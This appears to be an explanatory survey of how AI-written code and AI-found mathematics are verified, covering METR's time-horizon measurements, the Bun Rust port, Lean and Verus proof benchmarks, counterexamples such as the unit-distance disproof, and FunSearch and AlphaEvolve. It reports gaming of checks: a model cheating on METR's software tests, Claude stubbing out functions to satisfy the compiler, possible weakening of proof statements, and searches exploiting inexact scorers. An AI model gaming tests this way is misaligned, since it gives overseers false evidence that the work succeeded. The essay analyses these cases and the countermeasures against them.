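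METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting these attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

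Part of the trouble is that only five of the test suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. But the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours comes entirely from which passes are counted, and METR couldn't decide that from the tests. It had to find the cheating by other means, and any cheating it missed would make even the 11.3-hour figure too high.

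These results suggest that *q* in the sampling formula depends on the model as well as the tests. METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### What checked the Bun port

A good test suite can nevertheless support a very large piece of work. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its developers wrote most of it in a language called Zig. In May 2026, its creator used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, whose compiler rules out many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives an account of how he did it. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought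 Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.)

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript and doesn't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so Sumner could run it on the Rust version too. On Linux it has about 60,600 tests, which make 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

He had two other checks. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors after the first translation, and the copies of Claude worked through them as a list. Other copies reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but they found that it would free the same memory twice.

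When Sumner told Claude to get everything to compile, it satisfied the compiler by replacing functions that had errors with empty stubs. He stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround. The tests would presumably have exposed the stubs later, but the problem is the same one METR had, on a smaller scale.

When the whole suite passed on all platforms, Sumner checked that the tests were actually running, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code. Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but not in the new one, and the team has fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, `assert` always runs the expression inside it. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks almost identical, but the compiler leaves the expression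 out of the version that users receive. One such expression also did necessary work, so a feature that updates web pages during development broke in the released version but worked in the developers' version.

In another case, the translation kept a placeholder number, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceed that, but only a test with an enormous project would have revealed the error.

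The tests had also missed bugs in the old version, despite making well over a million comparisons. Sumner counts 128 that the new release fixes. The Rust version was still good enough for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which has run on it since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the tool.

This was an unusually favourable task for an AI system. Unlike someone writing a program from scratch, the system had an old program that showed how the new one should behave on almost any input, and tests that the old program's developers had spent years on.

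### Programs with proofs

A proof can cover every input at once. As *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains, verified code has three parts: the program, a specification, and a computer-checkable proof that the program meets it. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints to the code and an automatic solver tries to fill in the logical steps. In Lean, the programmer writes a series of commands that build the proof, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

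*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows all three parts for a function that reverses the digits of a whole number. The number must fit in 32 bits, so it can range from about -2.1 billion to 2.1 billion. If the reversed number doesn't fit, the function must return 0.

The program sets any minus sign aside and keeps two numbers, the digits still to process and the result so far. At each step it moves the last digit of the first number to the end of the second. Starting from 123 and 0, it reaches 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The specification describes the same process with whole numbers of unlimited size, so its calculations can't overflow partway through. It returns 0 if the final answer doesn't fit in 32 bits. The theorem is that, for every 32-bit input, the program finishes without an error and gives the same answer as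 the specification.

Most of the proof consists of finding a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats its steps. Here the invariant is that moving the remaining digits over to the current result according to the specification's rules will give the right final answer. This is true at the start, and each step keeps it true, so when no digits remain, the current result is the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and wrote a proof of about 150 lines in roughly two minutes.

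A computer could test this function on all 4.3 billion inputs. But a function that takes two such numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and one that takes a list of any length has infinitely many. Testing every input is infeasible for these functions, though the proof may be no harder than for the first one.

### How well models write these proofs

*Verina* (2025) introduced 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a specification and a reference program, and reported that models had particular trouble with the proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) tested nine models on generating a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program is correct. Its collection is much larger and includes tasks from Verina. In Dafny, 87.3% of the Verina tasks were solved by at least one of the nine models, compared with 46.8% in Verus. For the Lean version,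 *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives a figure of 25.4%. Success varied greatly by language, presumably because Dafny's solver automates so much of the proof, though the models may also have seen more Dafny in training.

In March 2026, AI systems were still much better at writing programs that passed tests than at proving programs correct. As the system in *WybeCoder* (2026) made more attempts at Verina and a similar benchmark, the share of problems for which it wrote a program that passed the tests approached 100%, while the share with a proof rose much more slowly. By August, general-purpose models with access to Lean could write both the program and the proof for most Verina problems. In *P³* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.3% of the tasks this way and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8%. Planning the program and the proof together, so that the model chooses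 a program it can prove correct, raised these figures to 72.0% and 74.6%.

Systems built for proving do better still. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* claims 96.8% on Verina for its system Aristotle. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) reports that their system EasyProver resolved all 189 tasks. "Resolved" includes any cases where EasyProver proved the statement false, which would mean that the program doesn't meet its specification as written. EasyProver also had a fixed statement to prove and didn't have to write the program, so its result isn't directly comparable with those in *P³*.

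The change has been fastest on VeriContest, a set of about a thousand competition problems in Rust that appeared in May 2026. GPT-5.5 had the best scores at first:

| Task for the model | Share solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 92% |
| Write the specification | 48% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 14% |
| Do all three from a description in English | 5% |

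By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems they derived from the problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Opus worked under different conditions from GPT-5.5, which had a single attempt at a Verus proof, while Opus could work for three hours in Lean and submit up to 40 versions. But when Serbanuta and colleagues ran Opus under the benchmark's own Verus rules on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it proved all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, proved all ten theorems in a sample for about 50 cents each.

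These are short programs. Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test, AEGIS, because the existing ones were nearly solved. It translates Rust solutions to programming puzzles into Lean and generates statements about them. The proofs have to deal with details of real code, such as arithmetic that might overflow or an index that might point past the end of a list. Given half an hour per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. But AEGIS also generates some statements that are meant to be false, and if the sample contains any of these, part of the remaining 47.3% could not be proved.

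An agent that can edit the proof file could also cheat by weakening the theorem, adding a convenient assumption or leaving a gap that Lean only marks as unfinished. Ganguly and colleagues prevent this by freezing the statement and rejecting any proof that contains a gap or an unapproved axiom. Serbanuta and colleagues do the same and also recheck every accepted proof from scratch. Taking these precautions is much simpler than finding every way to exploit a set of ordinary tests.

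### The specification problem

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would reduce the work of writing proofs about software enough for them to become common practice. His example of how much work they used to take is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day of expert work for every line of code. The recent results support his prediction that proofs would take less work, at least for short, self-contained programs. A system like seL4 is much harder to prove correct because its parts depend on one another.

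He also thinks that AI-written code will need proofs so that people can use it without reading it. But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets it, and the checker will accept a valid proof that it does. The author forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. The omission is easy to spot here but would be much harder to find in the specification of a payment system.

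Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but considers this progress because a specification is far quicker to write than a proof. That is surely true of seL4. But if AI writes both the program and the proof, what matters is whether people find the specification easier to get right than the program, and this varies a lot. A sorting program can be intricate, but its specification takes one sentence. The specification for reversing digits is practically a second program, and no shorter than the first. Its main advantage is that it can ignore the limits of machine arithmetic.

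The VeriContest scores suggest that models have found specifications harder to write than programs, since GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification only about half as often as a correct program. Newer models may well do better, but the October proofs aren't evidence of this because they started from specifications that experts had already reviewed. Bad specifications have also been a problem for researchers. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* left out six of the nine Lean subsets in the vericoding collection because of their specifications.

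A proof checker cannot compare a specification with what somebody intended. VeriContest instead tests each specification on examples. The specification must accept correct pairs of input and output and reject pairs that were deliberately made wrong. When Serbanuta and colleagues rewrote the specifications for Lean, this method confirmed 658 of the 1,007. For nearly all the others, they relied on an AI agent to compare the new version with the original, and for 178 of these the agent looked at only a sample of 40. They found no errors. They also ran 19,555 test cases on 105 of the translated Lean programs to check that they behaved like the Rust originals.

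So even with a machine-checked proof, people need tests and reading to check that the specification matches what they wanted. This is still better than relying on tests for the program itself, because someone can check a specification once and then use it to judge any number of candidate programs. The proving system EasyProver can also help by trying to refute each generated statement as well as prove it. If it refutes one that was meant to be true, the program or the specification contains a mistake. But this doesn't catch a specification that is true but too weak, like the one for sorting.

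For a program like Bun, the specification would have to cover everything that users rely on. One of the 19 regressions made an update command print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". A proof would have prevented this only if somebody had specified exactly how package names should appear on the screen. A programmer porting the code could avoid much of that work by using the old program as the specification and proving that the new one always behaves the same way. But the new program would then have the old one's bugs too. Sumner's translation did carry one over, an off-by-one error in the code that stores filenames.

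## Counterexamples and why some are cheap to check

A proof about a program has to cover every input, but one bad input is enough to show that the program is wrong. Conjectures in mathematics can fail in the same way. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power, as part of a more general claim. In 1966, L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin searched by computer and found that

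27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone can confirm this with pencil and paper, without knowing any number theory or how Lander and Parkin found the counterexample. Aragon reports in *One Tiny Map* that a program given only a range to search and an exact test found the same counterexample in 3.5 seconds.

### One example or infinitely many

Euler's conjecture has the form "every *n* has property *P*", where *n* is a list of five numbers. A computer can decide whether any given list has the property, and one list without it refutes the conjecture. Counterexamples can't always be checked this way, because the property may not be computable. The Collatz conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. If some starting number produced a sequence that grew for ever, a program following it would never finish,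 so it could never show that the number was a counterexample.

The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 also has the convenient form. Under the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture* gives its length as 216 characters. A computer can check such a map by expanding the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which rules out an inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and note that Lean verifications appeared the day it was announced.

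A single example can't refute a claim about how fast a quantity grows in the long run. Suppose someone claims that a quantity stays below *n*² once *n* is large enough. Finding that it exceeds *n*² at *n* = 1,000 doesn't refute this, because "large enough" might mean a million. Refuting it takes examples at arbitrarily large *n*, and since nobody can check infinitely many examples one at a time, someone has to prove that they exist.

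Even when a single number would be enough to refute a conjecture, mathematicians may be unable to find or check that number, and may have to prove that it exists instead. Among the whole numbers up to *n* that have no repeated prime factor, some have an even number of prime factors and the rest have an odd number. The Mertens conjecture is that these two counts always differ by less than √*n* when *n* is greater than 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele refuted it in 1985 by using the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to prove that a counterexample must exist, without finding one. Nobody has found one since, and the smallest one could be far too large for any computer to check.

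### Wagner's graph-building network

A computer can learn from failed candidates if it can measure how close each one comes to disproving a conjecture. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, used such a measure to search for counterexamples among graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges).

His program considers the possible edges one at a time. For each edge, a small neural network uses the choices made so far to compute a probability, and the program includes the edge with that probability. Once the program has decided on every edge, a formula scores the graph. The program builds many graphs this way, discards all but the best, and adjusts the network to make the choices in those graphs more likely. It also carries the very best graphs over to the next round. The network starts with no information about the problem, and Wagner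 mostly just changes the formula to search for a counterexample to a different conjecture.

One of his targets was a conjecture that every connected graph with *n* ≥ 3 vertices satisfies

*λ* + *μ* ≥ √(*n* − 1) + 1.

Here *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the table recording which vertices are joined, and *μ* is the largest number of edges one can choose with no two sharing a vertex. With *n* = 19, there are 171 possible edges. After about 5,000 rounds, which typically took a few hours on an ordinary computer, the program found a graph with two hubs. Each hub has eight vertices attached only to it, and the last vertex is joined to both hubs. The graph's *λ* is √10 and its *μ* is 2, so their sum is about 5.16, while the conjecture requires at least 5.24.

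Wagner later learned that Dragan Stevanović had already refuted this conjecture with a 600-vertex graph. On a second conjecture, the program searched 30-vertex graphs for days without finding a counterexample, but its best graphs all had a similar shape, a long path with a star near the middle. Wagner enlarged this pattern by hand and found a counterexample with 203 vertices. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve later used scores in a similar way to search for programs that build objects.

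### The unit-distance conjecture

The most important AI refutation so far that needed a proof concerns Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, since each point inside it has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. Erdős did better by using a longer distance. In a large grid of whole-number points, each point well inside has 12 others at distance 5, four along the grid lines and eight reached by moves such as 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these distances into 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Some longer distances give each point even more neighbours but need larger grids. With the best choices, the number of pairs is about *n* raised to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, for some constant *C*. This exponent falls very slowly towards 1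 as *n* grows.

Erdős believed that nothing could do essentially better, meaning that for any fixed *δ* > 0, the maximum number of pairs is below *n*^(1+*δ*) once *n* is large enough. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times *n*^(4/3), which is far above the growth Erdős expected.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had refuted the conjecture. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison states the result in Lean: there is a *δ* > 0 such that for every *N*, some set of *n* ≥ *N* points has at least *n*^(1+*δ*) unit distances. A single set of points would not have been enough to prove this, because the statement must hold for every *N*.

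### The construction

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the model's argument. It begins with Erdős's grid, whose points we can write as complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The move "3 across and 4 up, shrunk by a factor of 5" is the number (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has absolute value 1. To get many unit distances, we need many numbers of absolute value 1 that all fit into one grid.

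The model looked for them in larger number systems. A *number field* consists of the rational numbers together with roots of a polynomial, and it can be placed among the complex numbers in several ways, depending on which root is which. For example, 1 + √2 can become about 2.414 or −0.414. The fields in this construction have 2*f* such placements, in *f* mirror-image pairs, so each number in the field gives a point with *f* complex coordinates, one for each pair. These fields are CM fields, in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them.

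The argument then goes as follows.

1. Choose an ordinary prime, such as 101, that splits into *f* pairs of factors in the field. The number of ways to combine these factors grows exponentially with *f*. Not every combination corresponds to a number in the field, but they fall into a limited number of classes, so some class must contain a great many. Comparing the members of that class gives many numbers of absolute value 1. These are the moves.
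2. Take all the points of a suitable grid that lie inside a bounded region of the *f*-dimensional space. Applying a move to any point not too near the edge leads to another point in the region.
3. Keep only the first coordinate of every point. This gives a set of points in the ordinary plane. Different points stay different, and every move still covers a distance of exactly 1.
4. Repeat with larger and larger *f*.

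Each stage has at most *A*^*f* points, and the points have on average at least *B*^*f* neighbours at distance 1, where *A* and *B* are constants and *B* is greater than 1. Since *B*^*f* equals *A*^*f* raised to the power log *B* / log *A*, the average number of neighbours is at least a fixed positive power of the number of points, which contradicts the conjecture.

This requires fields with ever larger *f* but the same *A* and *B*. Number theorists have known how to construct them since the work of Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s. With the example numbers that Alon and colleagues use, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. OpenAI reports that Will Sawin, one of Alon's co-authors, has since raised the excess to 0.014.

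### How the model found it

According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search through proof strategies. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) says that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result at OpenAI. The model produced the mathematical argument in one go, and people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's programming tool Codex.

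Arul Shankar, another co-author, read the model's written reasoning and found that most of it was an attempt to refute the conjecture rather than prove it. The model went quickly through many ideas from different parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

Human experts had reasons not to try this approach. Most believed the conjecture. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one field and take more and more of its points, and that this gives the same bound as Erdős's whichever field one picks, so nothing suggested that changing the field at every step would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a series of fields, but kept their degree bounded because a growing degree seemed too hard to control.

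### Why people had to read the argument

A program can count the unit distances in a finite set of points, but this would not have helped here. With the example numbers above, even the number of points in a set has more than a billion billion digits. And counting the unit distances in one set, however large, would not show how many there are in the next.

At first, a proof checker couldn't verify the counterexample either. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and advocate of Lean, recalls in a post quoted by skybrian in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he immediately asked whether the counterexample had a Lean proof. It didn't, because the argument relies on class field theory, an area of number theory with very long proofs, and Lean's library lacked the parts it needed.

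So OpenAI asked mathematicians to read it. Sellke and Sawhney approached Daniel Litt because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction, and he was soon convinced. Nine mathematicians put their names to Alon and colleagues' paper, though not all of them acted as referees. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, writes that he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. The required expertise was narrow, and the checkers were lucky that the argument was short. Victor Wang suspects that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been somewhat longer.

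The readers also found that the model had used many primes where one is enough, and that its paper failed to cite closely related work. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong, and people have to read those proofs too.

Formal checking followed surprisingly quickly. On 28 May, the company Logical Intelligence published a 33,087-line Lean proof, described in its *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026). Its AI system wrote the proof but assumed two textbook theorems that Lean's library did not contain. Buzzard had found mistakes that Lean's kernel could not have detected in how an earlier version stated the theorems it assumed. By early July, plby had also published a Lean proof of the counterexample, in *Erdos90*.

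A weaker refutation was much easier to check. Erdős's original 1946 wording allowed at most *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) unit-distance pairs for some constant *C*. A refutation of that version only has to beat the bound for each *C*, and doesn't have to gain a fixed power of *n*. Alpöge did this in one page using more elementary number theory, and *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* reports that several AI systems turned the argument into a complete Lean proof in one working day.

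### Which refutations support the search claim

Wagner's graphs support the claim that a system needs an automatic check while it searches. His network received only scores, so without the formula it would have kept drawing edges at random. The search for a fifth-power counterexample to Euler's conjecture also had to test every candidate. The Jacobian case is less clear. A quick check was available throughout, but we can't tell from the 216-character map how much the search relied on it.

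The unit-distance refutation is evidence against the search claim. The model may well have reread and corrected its own reasoning, but no scoring program could have judged the construction, and Lean could not yet check the argument. Gowers says he could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample than a proof, by trying lots of things and getting lucky. That approach requires recognising a success, which here meant following a proof. The refutation fits the acceptance claim better, since the result became usable only after specialists had read it.

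### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is strong evidence for a conjecture only when the search would probably have found a counterexample if one existed. Suppose you think a conjecture is equally likely to be true or false, and your search has a 10% chance of finding a counterexample if one exists. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the conjecture is false falls only from 50% to about 47%.

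When a search finds no counterexample, it is usually hard to know how likely it was to find one if one existed. Wagner's first conjecture appears to hold for every graph with up to 18 vertices, and then fails at 19. Computers have tested the Mertens conjecture for every *n* up to 10¹⁶ without finding a failure, though mathematicians know there is one. Eighty years without a counterexample seemed to be strong evidence for the unit-distance conjecture, but Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks most of the effort in that time went into trying to prove it.

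## Evolving programs against a scoring function

Wagner's network began with no knowledge and learned to construct better graphs from their scores alone. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve start with a language model that can already program, so they need the scores only to choose which earlier programs to show the model when it writes the next one.

Both systems usually search for a program that builds or finds the object, because the program can be much shorter than the object itself. One of FunSearch's record sets contains 237,984 vectors, but a few lines of code generate it. A small edit to those lines can change the whole set in an orderly way, which is rarely possible when changing one vector at a time.

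### The loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that comes down to this:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, others = store.pick()       # favours high scores
    prompt = write_prompt(task, parent, others)
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    score  = scorer(child)              # runs the program
    if child is valid: store.add(child, score)
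```

The user supplies the scorer and a first program, which can be very crude. In FunSearch, the user can also keep most of the program unchanged as a skeleton, so the model rewrites only one important function.

The prompt in FunSearch contains two earlier versions of the function being evolved, the worse one first, and then the header of a third version for the model to complete. AlphaEvolve's prompt can also include scores, advice from the user and extracts from research papers. Its model outputs passages to find in the parent program and their replacements, so it can edit files of several hundred lines.

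A search that always builds on its best program can get stuck on a mediocre idea. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore divide FunSearch's stored programs into "islands" that develop separately. Every four hours, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from one of the surviving islands.

FunSearch takes about a million samples from a fast, fairly weak model. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro in the 2025 paper) and needs only thousands of samples, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to score one program. Testing new programs on easy cases first can reduce the computing needed.

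### A cap set of 512 vectors

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of vectors in which no three distinct vectors add up to zero modulo 3. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is zero modulo 3. Adding any of the four remaining vectors would also break it.

Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to check one by one.

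The function that FunSearch rewrites takes a vector and returns a number, its priority. The fixed skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't complete a forbidden triple, which is three vectors that sum to zero. The scorer runs this program and counts the vectors in the set. The result is easy to check because only one vector can complete a forbidden triple with any given pair. A computer needs one look-up per pair, or 130,816 for a set of 512 vectors.

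The first priority function gave every vector the same number. FunSearch found one that produces a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large. The function checks whether the same entry appears at equal distances from the two ends of the vector. From this, the researchers worked out an explicit description of the set by hand.

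They also used FunSearch to study how fast cap sets can grow with the dimension. The measure of this growth is the limit of *c*^(1/*n*) as *n* increases, where *c* is the number of vectors in the largest cap set in *n* dimensions. Any cap set gives a lower bound on this limit, because copies of it can be combined into cap sets in higher dimensions. The 512-vector set gives a bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, which is below the previous record of 2.2180. FunSearch did better by searching for *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The first one it found raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that the coordinates fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry and reached 2.2202. The best proven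 upper bound is 2.756, so the true value could still be much higher.

### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

The most publicised result from AlphaEvolve is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply each pair of blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues call 48 the first improvement on 49 in 56 years.

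In a scheme of this type, each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. The scheme works for all matrices if the weights satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, known as the Brent equations. The problem suits automatic search because a finite calculation can prove that a scheme works for infinitely many matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for the weights.

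AlphaEvolve was apparently not the first to reach 48 multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) notes that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result. Kaporin's paper on solving the Brent equations with complex numbers appeared in November 2024, about six months before AlphaEvolve. It used least squares, a conventional numerical method that needs no language model. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* also cites a 2024 note in which Kaporin checked a 48-multiplication scheme to within floating-point tolerance.

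The two schemes differ, though. Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with only rational weights, so it also works for ordinary real matrices. They cite later work by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, which found that Kaporin's scheme can't be transformed into AlphaEvolve's and requires complex numbers. So AlphaEvolve's scheme was new and more widely usable, but the claim that it was the first improvement in 56 years looks wrong.

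The practical gain is also uncertain, because the number of multiplications is easy to score but is only part of what makes a program fast. Larger matrices can be split into blocks repeatedly, and each level of splitting saves one multiplication in 49. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels save about 10%. But Dumas and colleagues' version also needs 315 additions and simple scalings at every step, and they say that turning it into fast software will take further work on memory use.

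### Results on 67 problems

In the 2025 paper, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%, leaving about 5% where it fell short. In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao and Wagner, who built the graph network, published a study of 67 problems. They report that AlphaEvolve matched the literature in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. The study is more informative than a list of successes because it includes failures and problems they had tried only briefly.

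For most of the problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score was the score of the best object it found. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little computation.

These examples show the range of results:

| Quantity | Goal | Best result from elsewhere | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit |
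|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Larger | 592 | 593 | At most 868 |
| Difference-basis ratio | Smaller | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | At least 2.434 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap constant | Smaller | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | At least 0.379005 |
| A constant for autocorrelations | Larger | 0.9016 | 0.961 | At most 1 |
| A constant in an uncertainty principle | Smaller | 0.3102 | 0.3216 | At least 0.2025 |
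| Hardy–Littlewood maximal constant | Larger | 1.5675 | 1.533 | Exactly 1.5675 |

The kissing number is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to *n*. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} works for *n* = 6. The goal is to minimise the square of the set's size divided by *n*, which is 16/6, or about 2.67, in this example. The earlier record used 128 numbers to cover every difference from 1 to 6,166.

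Some of the successes needed a lot of help. AlphaEvolve could not beat the difference-basis record until the researchers showed it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets. On a problem about Nikodym sets, another type of point set in finite geometry, it found much better constructions after they told it only what size was possible. They report that it always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. The autocorrelation result came partly from competition. AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962, then Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. When the researchers ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also came up with gradient-based methods and reached 0.961.

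Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), however, reports that mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Both may be right, since the few-hour figure is for people who had already gained experience on dozens of problems.

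AlphaEvolve may also succeed by recalling a known answer. For example, the best constant in the Hausdorff–Young inequality is known, and a bell-shaped Gaussian function attains it. AlphaEvolve proposed a Gaussian immediately or within two iterations, and Georgiev and colleagues think the model had recognised the inequality. They put the Hardy–Littlewood inequality in an unfamiliar form and saw no sign that the model recognised it. AlphaEvolve fell short of the known answer to that problem, even with hints. Two problems don't prove much, but they suggest that matching a published result is weaker evidence of good searching than beating one.

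### How the search exploited the scorer

In the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a function with a high value of a certain ratio of integrals. They let it submit any function, and the scorer estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the search eventually produced a highly irregular function that made the numerical estimates inaccurate and so got an impossibly high score.

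For example, suppose a scorer estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. A function that equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else gets an estimated area of 1, but its true area is 0. Nobody would write such a function by accident, but a search that keeps whatever scores best may well find something like it.

Checks on conditions that must hold everywhere have the same weakness. If a function must never be negative and the scorer tests a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between them can still pass. In some other experiments, the score depended on answers from a cheap language model, and the search exploited that model's mistakes.

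These false acceptances were easy to notice because the scores were absurd. The true value for the first problem provably can't exceed 0.411. A small false gain would be harder to spot on a problem with no such limit nearby, and many of AlphaEvolve's real improvements are small. For example, its improvement on the minimum overlap constant is in the sixth decimal place.

One remedy is to allow only objects that the scorer can measure exactly. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now use step functions with steps of fixed width, whose integrals are finite sums. Another remedy is to use exact arithmetic. For the uncertainty principle, they had a fast scorer that used ordinary rounded arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. The search needs millions of checks, so a user can run it with the fast scorer, then check the final result once with the slow one and accept it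 only if the two scores agree.

### Which problems have a useful score

Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions for FunSearch to work well. There must be an efficient, automatic way to score a candidate, the score must show how much better one candidate is than another, and it should be possible to isolate the part of the program that matters. Packings and constructions that improve a numerical bound often meet these conditions.

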